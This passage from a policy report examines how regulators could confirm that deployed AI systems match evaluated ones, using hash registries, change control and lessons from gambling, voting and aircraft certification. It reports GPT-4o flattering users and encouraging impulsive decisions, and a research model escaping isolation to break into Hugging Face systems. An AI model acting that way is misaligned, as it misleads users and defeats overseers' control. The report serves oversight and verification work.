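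The standard tools did not fully support this in 2025. The documentation for Sigstore's signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes storing model-card information in the signed file as a future use. Developers could already sign a separate statement containing the hash and test results, but customers' software might not have been able to read it.

Signing a claim also doesn't make it true. CoSAI answers that customers can stop trusting a signer who makes false claims. That seems reasonable for a software supplier that publishes every week. But a safety regulator needs to catch a false claim before release, so it would still have to inspect the laboratory or repeat some of the tests.

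### Replicate's hash-named versions

Replicate identifies each model version by a hash, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and call the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample, and they treat Replicate as evidence that fixed versions are practical in a commercial service.

They write that the evaluator can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. This slightly overstates the case, because Replicate matches the hash to the files on computers the customer can't inspect. The result also depends on what the hash covers. If the packaged software downloads its weights from elsewhere when it starts, a hash of the package alone won't detect a change in the weights.

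Some models on the site change over time. Replicate's *Official models* promises that the models Replicate maintains have a stable interface and are always up to date with the latest version. The names of these models therefore work like aliases, and an evaluator who needs a fixed system has to record and request a specific hash.

### When the hash changes but the model barely does

The main practical difficulty is that a hash is far more sensitive than any safety test. Providers routinely change model files in ways that have little or no effect on behaviour:

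- **Resharding** divides the same weights into different files. If a provider repacks the 28 files as 14 files of 10 GB, every file hash and the root change, but the model does not.
- **Format conversion** stores the same numbers in another file layout, perhaps because different serving software needs it.
- **Quantization** changes the numbers themselves. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the example model from 140 GB to about 35 GB, and may or may not change its behaviour noticeably.
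- **Adapters** can cause the opposite problem, since a separately loaded one leaves the main hashes unchanged. If the provider merges the adapter into the weights, most of the file hashes change.

One way to deal with resharding is to hash each *tensor* (a named block of weights) instead of each file. The hashes then stay the same however the provider divides the weights into files, and can stay the same after format conversion if the program always reads the numbers in the same order. Sigstore's documentation mentions tensors as a possible unit, but version 1.1.1 supports only files and pieces of files. Tensor hashes wouldn't help with quantization, because it changes the numbers.

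A registry therefore needs to record *approved derivations*, which are altered copies linked to an approved original. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every derived model, including quantized and fine-tuned ones, with a chain back to the original. The chain shows where a copy came from, but a separate check is needed to establish whether the original's safety results still apply.

For resharding and simple format conversion, the registrar can compare the tensors directly. If they are identical and the same software reads them, there is little reason to repeat the safety tests. For quantization, the registrar can run the same converter on the original weights and check whether the output has the same hash as the quantized weights. This works only if the conversion is repeatable, so the record must include the converter's version, its settings, and any data it used to choose how to round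 the weights. A matching hash then proves that the conversion was the declared one, and a bridging test can show whether it changed the model's behaviour too much.

*Training witnesses*, which are records made during training, might make some links between model versions easier to check. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a "quasi-geometric" fingerprint that lets a verifier link a later checkpoint to a recorded one by how close their weights are. This could help establish a model's ancestry, but it is poor evidence about safety, because a small edit aimed at a model's refusals could leave the weights very close to the original.

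### Stored files and running models

A provider could pass a file check and still serve a different model by keeping the approved files in one folder and loading the model from another. This can also happen without any intent to deceive, because some serving software quantizes weights as it loads them. Users can then be served an 8-bit model while the approved 16-bit files remain unchanged on disk.

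CoSAI suggests verifying the files immediately before loading them, which leaves less time for anyone to swap them. *Sentry* (2025) computes the hash tree on the graphics processor after the weights are loaded there. But an outsider still needs a reason to believe the reported hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed using protected hardware to compare hashes from training, evaluation and deployment, and estimated that this was one to four years away.

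### Slot machines

Gambling regulators have long had to check that the software in a machine is the software they approved. The manufacturer sends its program to a test laboratory, which may belong to the regulator or to a private company such as Gaming Laboratories International (GLI). The laboratory tests the program and records its hash or a similar signature, and the regulator adds the program to a list of approved software. Inspectors or casino staff check the installed program against the list when a machine goes into service, during spot checks, and often before the casino pays a very large jackpot.

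GLI-11, the laboratory's standard for gaming machines, requires a way to check the program independently of the game's own software. Otherwise, a rigged program could report the hash of the approved one. An inspector might connect a separate device, or remove the storage chip and read it elsewhere. Someone inspecting an AI model has the same problem if they ask the provider's server for the model's hash, but they usually can't remove the server's storage to check.

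Operators and insiders have both defeated the system in Nevada. In 1989 regulators found that American Coin, a large operator of gambling machines, had used video poker programs that cheated players out of royal-flush jackpots. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the state's Gaming Control Board whose job was to look for flaws in game software, used his access to rig slot machines. The scheme was discovered in 1995 after an accomplice's suspicious keno win in Atlantic City. A registry for AI models would have the same weakness if one employee could change both the approved list and the program that checks models against it.

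### Trusted builds for voting machines

Voting regulation also covers an earlier step, converting reviewed source code into the program that runs on a machine. In a *trusted build*, this happens under controlled conditions, so that the installed program comes from the code that was reviewed.

The US Election Assistance Commission runs the federal certification programme for voting systems, which manufacturers join voluntarily. Its *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0* required the manufacturer, before certification, to document the trusted build, deposit the software in a repository, and create tools for identifying the certified system. The commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023) came with a list of items the laboratory deposits, including the source code, its file signatures, the finished program, and a detailed description of the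 computer setup used to build it. Another expert could use these to try to repeat the build.

Under EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), the laboratory must verify the trusted build and the deposited materials at the end of each round of testing. It must also test the identification tools. If a manufacturer wants to reuse old test results for a component, the laboratory must show that the component is identical to the one already tested, and must still repeat some tests of the complete system. The laboratory can't accept payment that depends on the result, and must keep its records for at least five years after the last test.

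The build tools need checking too, because a compromised tool could add malicious code to a clean program. VotingWorks' *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies* describes how one manufacturer checks all the outside tools in its build system against known hashes or signatures.

Local election officials do the last comparison. EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* lists support for their checks on delivery and before elections among the programme's purposes. These checks matter because the software counties run can differ from the version that was approved. In 2003, several years before the federal programme began, a California state audit found that the manufacturer Diebold had installed uncertified software in all 17 counties that used its machines.

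An AI regulator couldn't fully adopt the trusted build. A voting laboratory can rebuild a program from its source code, but repeating a frontier training run would be far too expensive. The regulator could instead repeat the steps after training, starting with the evaluated checkpoint and redoing the conversion that produced the deployment files.

### Designing a reference registry

A reference registry is the trusted list against which an inspector compares a provider's files. Each entry needs a version name, a root hash, the hash function, the link to any parent version, the signed test claims and a current status. The status is necessary because a signature stays valid after a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons. Part of the registry for Heron 3 might look like this:

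| Root hash | Contents | Link to the parent version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71bd…4a90 | 16-bit weights, checkpoint 412000 | None; this is the original | Source for conversions only |
| 9f3a…e21c | 8-bit weights in 64 files | Registrar repeated the conversion and got the same hash | Evaluated and approved |
| 40b6…d9e3 | The same 8-bit weights in 32 files | All tensors identical to 9f3a…e21c | Approved without new tests |
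| c81f…5a07 | 4-bit weights | Conversion repeated; harmful answers rose by 1.1 to 3.4 points (95% interval; accepted limit 2 points) | Not approved |
| e2d4…76bc | Customer-service adapter | Tested only with 9f3a…e21c | Approved for that combination |

The developer shouldn't be the only holder of the register, because the developer could then change an entry after a problem came to light. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), the publisher of a public model gives its weights to a trusted registrar, who checks their structure and publishes an identifier before anyone uses the model. Developers of secret models would probably resist handing over their weights, so the registrar could instead send staff to run the hashing program on the developers' machines while the evaluators load the model.

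A sensible arrangement would divide the roles so that no single organisation could rewrite the log's history unnoticed. The regulator would approve entries, a separate organisation would run the public log, and outside witnesses would check it. Evaluators would sign their own results, and the developer would sign each submission so that it couldn't later deny having made it.

**Can it publish hashes of secret weights?** Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash. A hash can confirm a guess, though *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about their contents. For example, anyone who suspects the exact wording of a short system prompt can hash the guess and see if it matches. Nobody could guess 140 GB of weights, but their hash could still help a thief prove to a buyer that a stolen copy was genuine. Publishing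 a separate hash for each tensor could reveal more. If a company built its secret model on a public one and left some tensors unchanged, anyone could find the matching hashes.

The registry can avoid these leaks by publishing a *commitment*, which in its simplest form is a hash of the root together with a long secret random number. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) states that a commitment must be *hiding*, meaning it reveals nothing about the model, and *binding*, meaning the developer can't later claim it refers to a different model. An inspector who receives the random number can check the files against the public commitment. Nobody else can use the commitment to test a guess or authenticate a stolen copy. For models with downloadable weights, the registry can publish the ordinary hashes.

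A hash doesn't help investigators after an accident if the developer has deleted the model. If a copy of the weights were held in *escrow*, stored for use under agreed conditions, investigators could repeat the tests or check a disputed conversion. But a regulator that stored the weights of every frontier model would be a very attractive target for thieves.

A substituted model can be detected by comparing its hash with the registered one, so the regulator doesn't have to keep the copy itself. The developer could reduce the risk by storing an encrypted copy with an independent custodian and dividing the decryption key among three parties, any two of whom could unlock it. The main remaining danger is that the copy becomes unreadable or the parties lose their parts of the key. The custodian should test recovery every year by decrypting the copy on an isolated machine and comparing its hash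 with the registered one.

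## Controlling changes to prompts, tools, filters and serving software

The registry entry for Heron 3's weights could stay correct for a year even if the provider changed the rest of the product every week. Providers can change prompts, tools, filters and server code faster than weights because these changes require no training. Developers manage them through *change control*, an internal procedure that sets who can alter a live system and what evidence they need first. An auditor can use the records to trace the served system back to the evaluated one, change by change.

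### The steps of a controlled change

A version control system stores prompts, tool descriptions, filter thresholds, router rules and default settings, and keeps every old version along with the author and time of each edit. A named person other than the author must then approve each change. Software should enforce this rule. For example, the servers can load only prompts whose hashes an approver has signed, so that an unreviewed prompt won't run.

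The developer should then test the whole product, since an instruction about response length can affect the quality of code. It should decide in advance how much loss in performance it will accept, as for a bridging test. The amount of testing depends on how serious the change is. Aircraft regulators have detailed rules for judging this.

A change that passes goes into a trial, which engineers call a soak period. Staff or a small share of users run the new version for days or weeks, because some faults appear only in long sessions or heavy traffic. A trial on users complicates approval because it puts two versions in service at once. The developer also needs a *rollback*, a rehearsed way of returning to the previous version.

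Given a product and a time, the log should tell an auditor which manifest applied. One entry for Heron 3 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | heron-3-change-0187; asks for shorter answers in the consumer app's system prompt |
| Versions | Prompt 0ea9…f714 becomes 6b2c…d845; full text of both attached |
| People | Author R. Osei; approver L. Brandt, 2 November 2026 |
| Safety test | Harmful answers: between 0.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher (95% interval; accepted limit 2 points) |
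| Coding test | Tasks solved: between 1.7 points lower and 0.5 points higher (95% interval; accepted limit 2 points) |
| Trial | Staff on the public version, 3–9 November; 2% of users, 10–16 November |
| Rollback | Return to 0ea9…f714 if either limit is exceeded; rehearsed on 3 November in four minutes |
| In service | Web app from 17 November, 09:00 UTC; phone apps from 18 November, 14:30 UTC |

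An urgent fix can't wait two weeks. One senior person could approve it immediately and leave the remaining tests for later, provided the record shows which tests were unfinished while people were using the new version.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes. None of them altered the model's weights, and customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

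On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The change was a misjudgement more than a fault, since the company had measured the loss and explained the change in a product notice. But for almost five weeks, any result measured at high effort described a setting most users no longer used.

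On 26 March Anthropic released a change to make resuming a session after more than an hour away quicker and cheaper. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made it do so on every later turn too, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

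The last change was a line in the system prompt, released with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time (an *ablation*) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

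Each change affected different users on different dates, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems through staff use or its evaluations. Some users had good evidence of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from studying code before editing it towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed every claim in the audit.

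Anthropic responded by adopting several of the steps above. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the Claude Code system prompt, and said it had built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable, and said more staff would use the exact public version. This last measure may be the most useful for the effort it takes, because staff who use a different version are partly testing a different product.

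Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full, rejecting the charge that it had not been open with users. A commenter quoted by InfoQ complained more narrowly that Anthropic had published benchmark results and then changed the prompt without telling users. This complaint matters more for verification. Another user reported that the length instructions were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but the words the user quoted, "short and concise", aren't the ones Anthropic withdrew, so the user may have found a different instruction. A dated public history of the prompt would have made this much easier to check.

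### Anthropic's server faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the previous summer, when the faults were in the software that runs the models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that, from 5 August, the router sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that accepted much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, increased the share of misrouted requests, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users sent to the wrong server once were likely to be sent there again, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

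On 25 August a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, started putting occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word. They removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but it had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. With the workaround gone, the system could fail to consider the most probable word. The bug came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

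Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its servers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change. A readable change log would have been a good place to start looking for the cause. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users whose detailed reports helped the company isolate the bugs.

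Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations, started running quality tests continuously on its live systems, and added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the published test for the compiler bug printed results instead of passing or failing, and that the company's main answer was more evaluations.

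Hearn has a point, because evaluations are poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and those requests fail 20 percentage points more often than others, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 points. With a success rate of about 70%, a tester would need roughly 1.3 million requests on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. A program that compares the intended server with the actual one could raise an alarm at the first misrouted request.

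The public dates for the routing fault also conflict. On 9 September the incident log listed it as resolved, with an end date of 4 September, but according to the later report the fix was not fully rolled out until 18 September. To determine what a customer received on 10 September, an auditor needs the date the fix was completed on each platform.

### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used when replying to people on the social network X. Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white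 genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the editor got around xAI's existing review process. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

xAI said it would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

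Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had restored old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. In *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the statement, xAI says the fault was independent of the underlying language model. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

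That may not be the whole explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had itself changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, before the code update, to say that the bot should not avoid politically incorrect claims. The instructions that xAI later blamed contained a similar line, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the stray code and how much from the deliberate edit.

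Signing prompt files might have stopped the May edit, but not necessarily the July one, because other code can add text after the servers check the file. The check has to cover the final text the model receives, and a manifest should store that same text.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update, by contrast, did change the weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released a retrained version in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly more *sycophantic*. It flattered users and also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

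OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

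Results on the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery before the rollback. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began returning to the old model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT therefore ran at least three systems under the name GPT-4o in less than a week: the old model, the new one, and the new one with a corrective prompt.

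A hash registry would have shown that the weights had changed, but not that the new model was worse. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle updates, add sycophancy tests, and change its release process so that problems with deception or personality could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

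### Why the tests missed the effects

Outsiders played a large part in exposing most of these problems, though OpenAI's expert testers had an early hint. Users try far more things than any test suite covers, but their complaints are hard to interpret. In 2025, for example, users correctly reported that Claude had got worse, but some also speculated that Anthropic was limiting quality on purpose, which the company denied (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*).

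Small losses are hard to measure. Suppose a prompt change lowers the share of coding tasks a model solves from 70% to 67%. If the developer tests each version on separate tasks, it needs about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it runs both versions on the same tasks, and one task in ten has a different outcome between versions, about 860 tasks are enough.

Running more of the same tests wouldn't have caught the caching bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, or the sycophancy, which no release test measured. Developers can add a permanent test after each incident, but that only helps catch the same fault if it recurs. To catch new kinds of fault, they need trials with real users and a quick way to match complaints to the change log.

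### What published prompts can't prove

Publishing prompts lets outsiders read the instructions and compare versions, as Willison did with Anthropic's. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies that published their prompts, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

But a published prompt doesn't prove that the servers are using it, or that no other code adds to it. Grok's July failure happened after xAI had started publishing its prompts. Reading a prompt also doesn't show what effects it will have. Anthropic's length limit looked harmless even to the people who had tested it for weeks. And the prompt is only one component, so someone reading Claude Code's prompt couldn't have found the caching bug.

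A provider could strengthen its publication of prompts by recording each prompt's hash in a transparency log before using the prompt. Someone would still have to check which prompt the running service had loaded, as with weights.

### OpenAI's reviews from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI tightened its requirements after a July incident in which a research model escaped its isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

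Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily it can be monitored, partly by replaying records of past coding work. It also installs the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, configured as they are for the public. This should make evidence from internal use more relevant to the released product. Models undergo further evaluations before public release, and the most capable ones also undergo outside testing.

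These reviews happen when a model moves between stages, so they don't replace everyday change control. The GPT-4o update would fit such a review well because it was a newly trained model about to be released to the public. But an edit to Grok's prompt or a new default in Claude Code changes a product that is already public, without moving it to a new stage. The reviews are also internal, with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group able to examine the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board overseeing them. A regulator would therefore need access to the review records to confirm which configuration each review approved.

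## Major and minor changes in aircraft certification

A developer that changes its product every week can't repeat every safety test each time, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes call for new evidence. Aviation regulators sort changes by their effect on safety, let manufacturers approve many of the small ones themselves, and require a new certificate for the largest. These rules failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, and several official reviews have examined why.

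### What a type certificate covers

A manufacturer needs a *type certificate* before a new airliner design can enter service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues it in the EU. The certificate covers the design, not individual aeroplanes. AOPA's *Shop Talk*, an advice column for aircraft owners, explains that US rules define a design by its drawings and specifications, together with a list of them that works much like a manifest.

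The certificate also records operating limits and the *certification basis*, the versions of the safety rules the design had to meet. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a collection of European rules and guidance, treats a change to any of these as a change to the certificate, even if no part of the aircraft changes. An AI regulator could likewise treat opening a model to a new group of users as a change, even if the weights and prompts stayed the same.

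### Minor and major changes

Under section 21.93 of the US federal aviation rules, available in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is *minor* if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics, or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is *major*. The European rule, 21.A.91, is almost the same but adds environmental characteristics and the data used for purposes such as crew training.

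"Appreciable" is vague, so EASA lists conditions that make a change major. Some concern the aircraft, such as whether the change alters the operating limits or affects a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Others concern the evidence, and are met if the company needs a considerable amount of new data or a test method that EASA hasn't accepted for that kind of change. The evidence conditions would suit AI well, because a developer usually knows whether it has an accepted way to measure an effect before it knows how large the effect is.

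For a major change in the US, the company must give the FAA its data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, and certify that it has complied. The company can approve a minor change by a method acceptable to the FAA before sending any data. In Europe, EASA can approve both major and minor changes, and so can an authorised company within the limits of its authorisation. A minor change must still meet the safety rules.

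EASA limits each approval to the configurations that the company assessed, so the approval may not cover an aircraft that already has other modifications. The Heron 3 registry limits its approval of the customer-service adapter in the same way.

### Significant and substantial changes

Under section 21.19 of the US rules, a manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would need a "substantially complete investigation" of whether the product meets the rules. Regulators call this a *substantial* change. Under EASA's guidance, a change is substantial when most of the old evidence no longer applies and the manufacturer can't fill the gap by arguing that the new design resembles the old one. EU AI law has a similar term, "substantial modification", but defines it separately.

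For other major changes, the regulator must decide which version of the safety rules applies, because the rules tighten over the years and a design approved decades ago may not meet today's. By default, Section 21.101 and its European counterpart, 21.A.101, require the change and the areas it affects to meet the current rules. The manufacturer can use older rules if the change is not *significant*, if an area is unaffected, or if meeting the current rules would be impractical or add little to safety.

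A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. EASA's examples include pressurising a cabin designed without pressurisation.

| Class | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | The company can approve it under agreed procedures |
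| Major, not significant | An appreciable effect, but the basic design and assumptions still hold | Needs fuller evidence; older safety rules usually still apply |
| Major and significant | The configuration, construction principles or assumptions no longer hold | The change and affected areas must meet current rules, with some exceptions |
| Substantial | Nearly all the work of showing compliance must be redone | New type certificate; the whole product must meet current rules |

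A manufacturer could try to avoid the stricter classes by splitting a large change into small ones. The rules therefore require regulators to consider earlier changes too. In EASA's example, a company proposes a 5% weight increase after earlier increases of 4% and 3%. If the earlier increases did not bring in newer safety rules, the company must account for a total of about 12%.

EASA also groups changes that depend on one another. Lengthening the fuselage to carry more passengers may require increasing thrust, so the two changes count together, while an unrelated cockpit upgrade counts separately. The model name doesn't affect whether a change is classified as significant. A manufacturer can make a significant change without renaming the aircraft, or rename it after an insignificant one.

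### Software changes

Aircraft software has a level based on how serious a failure could be, with Level A the most critical. Under EASA's guidance, almost any change to the running code at Level A or B, however small, is major if a failure could have serious effects. The exception is a change to a setting that stays within a range the company has already verified. Less critical Level C code can change more freely, but a deep change, such as rewriting it for a new processor, is also major.

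A separate test applies to security. A change that could allow unauthorised electronic access is major if the company has to guard against an unsafe condition as a result. EASA's examples include a new connection between the flight controls and a less protected network, and a change to the security controls between them.

### Companies that classify their own changes

Regulators don't have enough staff to examine every new bracket or cable, so they delegate much of this work. EASA lets companies known as *approved design organisations* classify changes and approve minor ones themselves. Some can also approve certain major changes.

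The company doesn't have to send EASA its evidence for each minor change it approves, but it must keep the evidence and produce it when EASA asks. It needs to describe the change in as much detail as if EASA were approving it, so that an auditor can assess the decision later. The company should also record its reasons for the classification, and consult EASA if in doubt. Under EASA guidance, the company should name the people authorised to sign the classifications it submits to the agency for approval.

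An AI regulator could use the same arrangement and check a random sample of the changes that a developer had classified as minor. If 5% of the classifications were wrong, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, so sampling would be a good way to detect general carelessness. But if a developer made 400 changes and misclassified only one, the same sample would have a 15% chance of including it. The regulator would therefore also need to select some changes based on their potential danger, such as every change to a filter.

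A regulator could also do some of the company's work itself and compare the results. The FAA recently did this for a different task, the final safety check on each finished aeroplane. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency and Boeing had done these checks in alternate weeks since September 2025. The FAA returned the whole task to Boeing for the 737 MAX and 787 in July 2026, after finding that both sides were reaching similar results. An AI regulator could go further and classify the same changes as the developer, without seeing the developer's answers, to measure disagreement directly.

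### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes the aircraft as the 12th derivative of a design first certified in 1967. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight control function called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

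JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, it extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. The review's chair said MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. But Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments, and the certification process failed to identify the extra work that the new version could create for pilots.

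One compliance test still relied on an old assumption. Boeing had to show that the aircraft handled acceptably after three seconds of unwanted stabiliser movement. It used the ordinary electric trim's speed of 0.2 degrees per second, although MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27, which would have taken it about a third further in the same time.

Information about the change did not reach everyone who needed it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the modifications, which significantly increased the function's ability to lower the nose (AIN, 2020). FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the people approving pilot training said they did not. JATR also found that Boeing's information about MCAS reached disconnected groups in fragments. Because MCAS was removed from the draft crew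 manual, the board that assessed training needs also lacked full information about it.

The review's scope was a separate problem because it covered only changes and the areas they affected. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This sensing system fell outside the review because it was the same as on the previous 737 and the new design did not affect it. Yet preliminary evidence indicated that both crashes involved an interaction between the sensing system and MCAS. JATR members recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change".

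According to JATR, the FAA's guidance on what counts as a substantial change focused on large structural changes and did not include software changes or new roles for the crew. FAA officials also disagreed about how to apply the rules.

The reviews differ in how strongly they blame the rules themselves. JATR concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process for changed products, and that this process worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with cumulative effects and with interactions between systems and pilots. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further, arguing that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory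 system "fundamentally flawed".

The evidence supports changing both the rules and how companies report changes. A wider review might have covered the sensor, but it wouldn't have helped engineers who didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a developer widened an agent's permissions after the safety review and told only the team running the tests.

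### Reforms after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it won't operate repeatedly (Insurance Journal, 2020). Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, which tightened oversight of the work that the FAA delegates. The Act also addresses the missing information about MCAS by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew.

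Reform of the classification rules has been much slower. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) describes a committee the agency set up in April 2024. It had submitted 14 recommendations by March 2026, when the FAA extended its work to July 2026. The committee's tasks included finding objective criteria to separate significant changes from substantial ones and writing guidance for judging a change by its effects on the whole aircraft.

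In August 2026 the US rules still contained the exceptions that JATR had examined. According to the Department of Transportation OIG, its recommendation to update them is still open. In June 2026 the FAA proposed other amendments, which the Department of Transportation describes as deregulatory. The FAA expects them to make certifying new and changed aircraft cheaper and faster without reducing safety.

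Approving one version of an aircraft can also lead to new requirements for the others. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX 10 in October 2026 triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

### Five changes to Heron 3

A regulator applying these tests to an AI model would need to replace weight and structural strength with properties such as the rate of harmful answers, dangerous abilities, honesty and reliability. A minor change would then be one with no appreciable effect on anything the safety evidence covers. Five possible changes to Heron 3 show how this might work.

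Fine-tuning Heron 3 on recent conversations is a major change, even if the developer expects little effect. The weights influence every answer, much as Level A code can affect a critical flight function. OpenAI expected its April 2025 GPT-4o update to be subtle but had to withdraw it within days. A model from a new training run would be a substantial change, because most of the old test results would no longer apply.

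The review should also cover the filters, even if they are unchanged. A filter trained on Heron 3's answers could miss harmful answers that the new weights produce in different wording. Like the 737's unchanged sensor, the old filter could become a problem because of changes elsewhere in the system.

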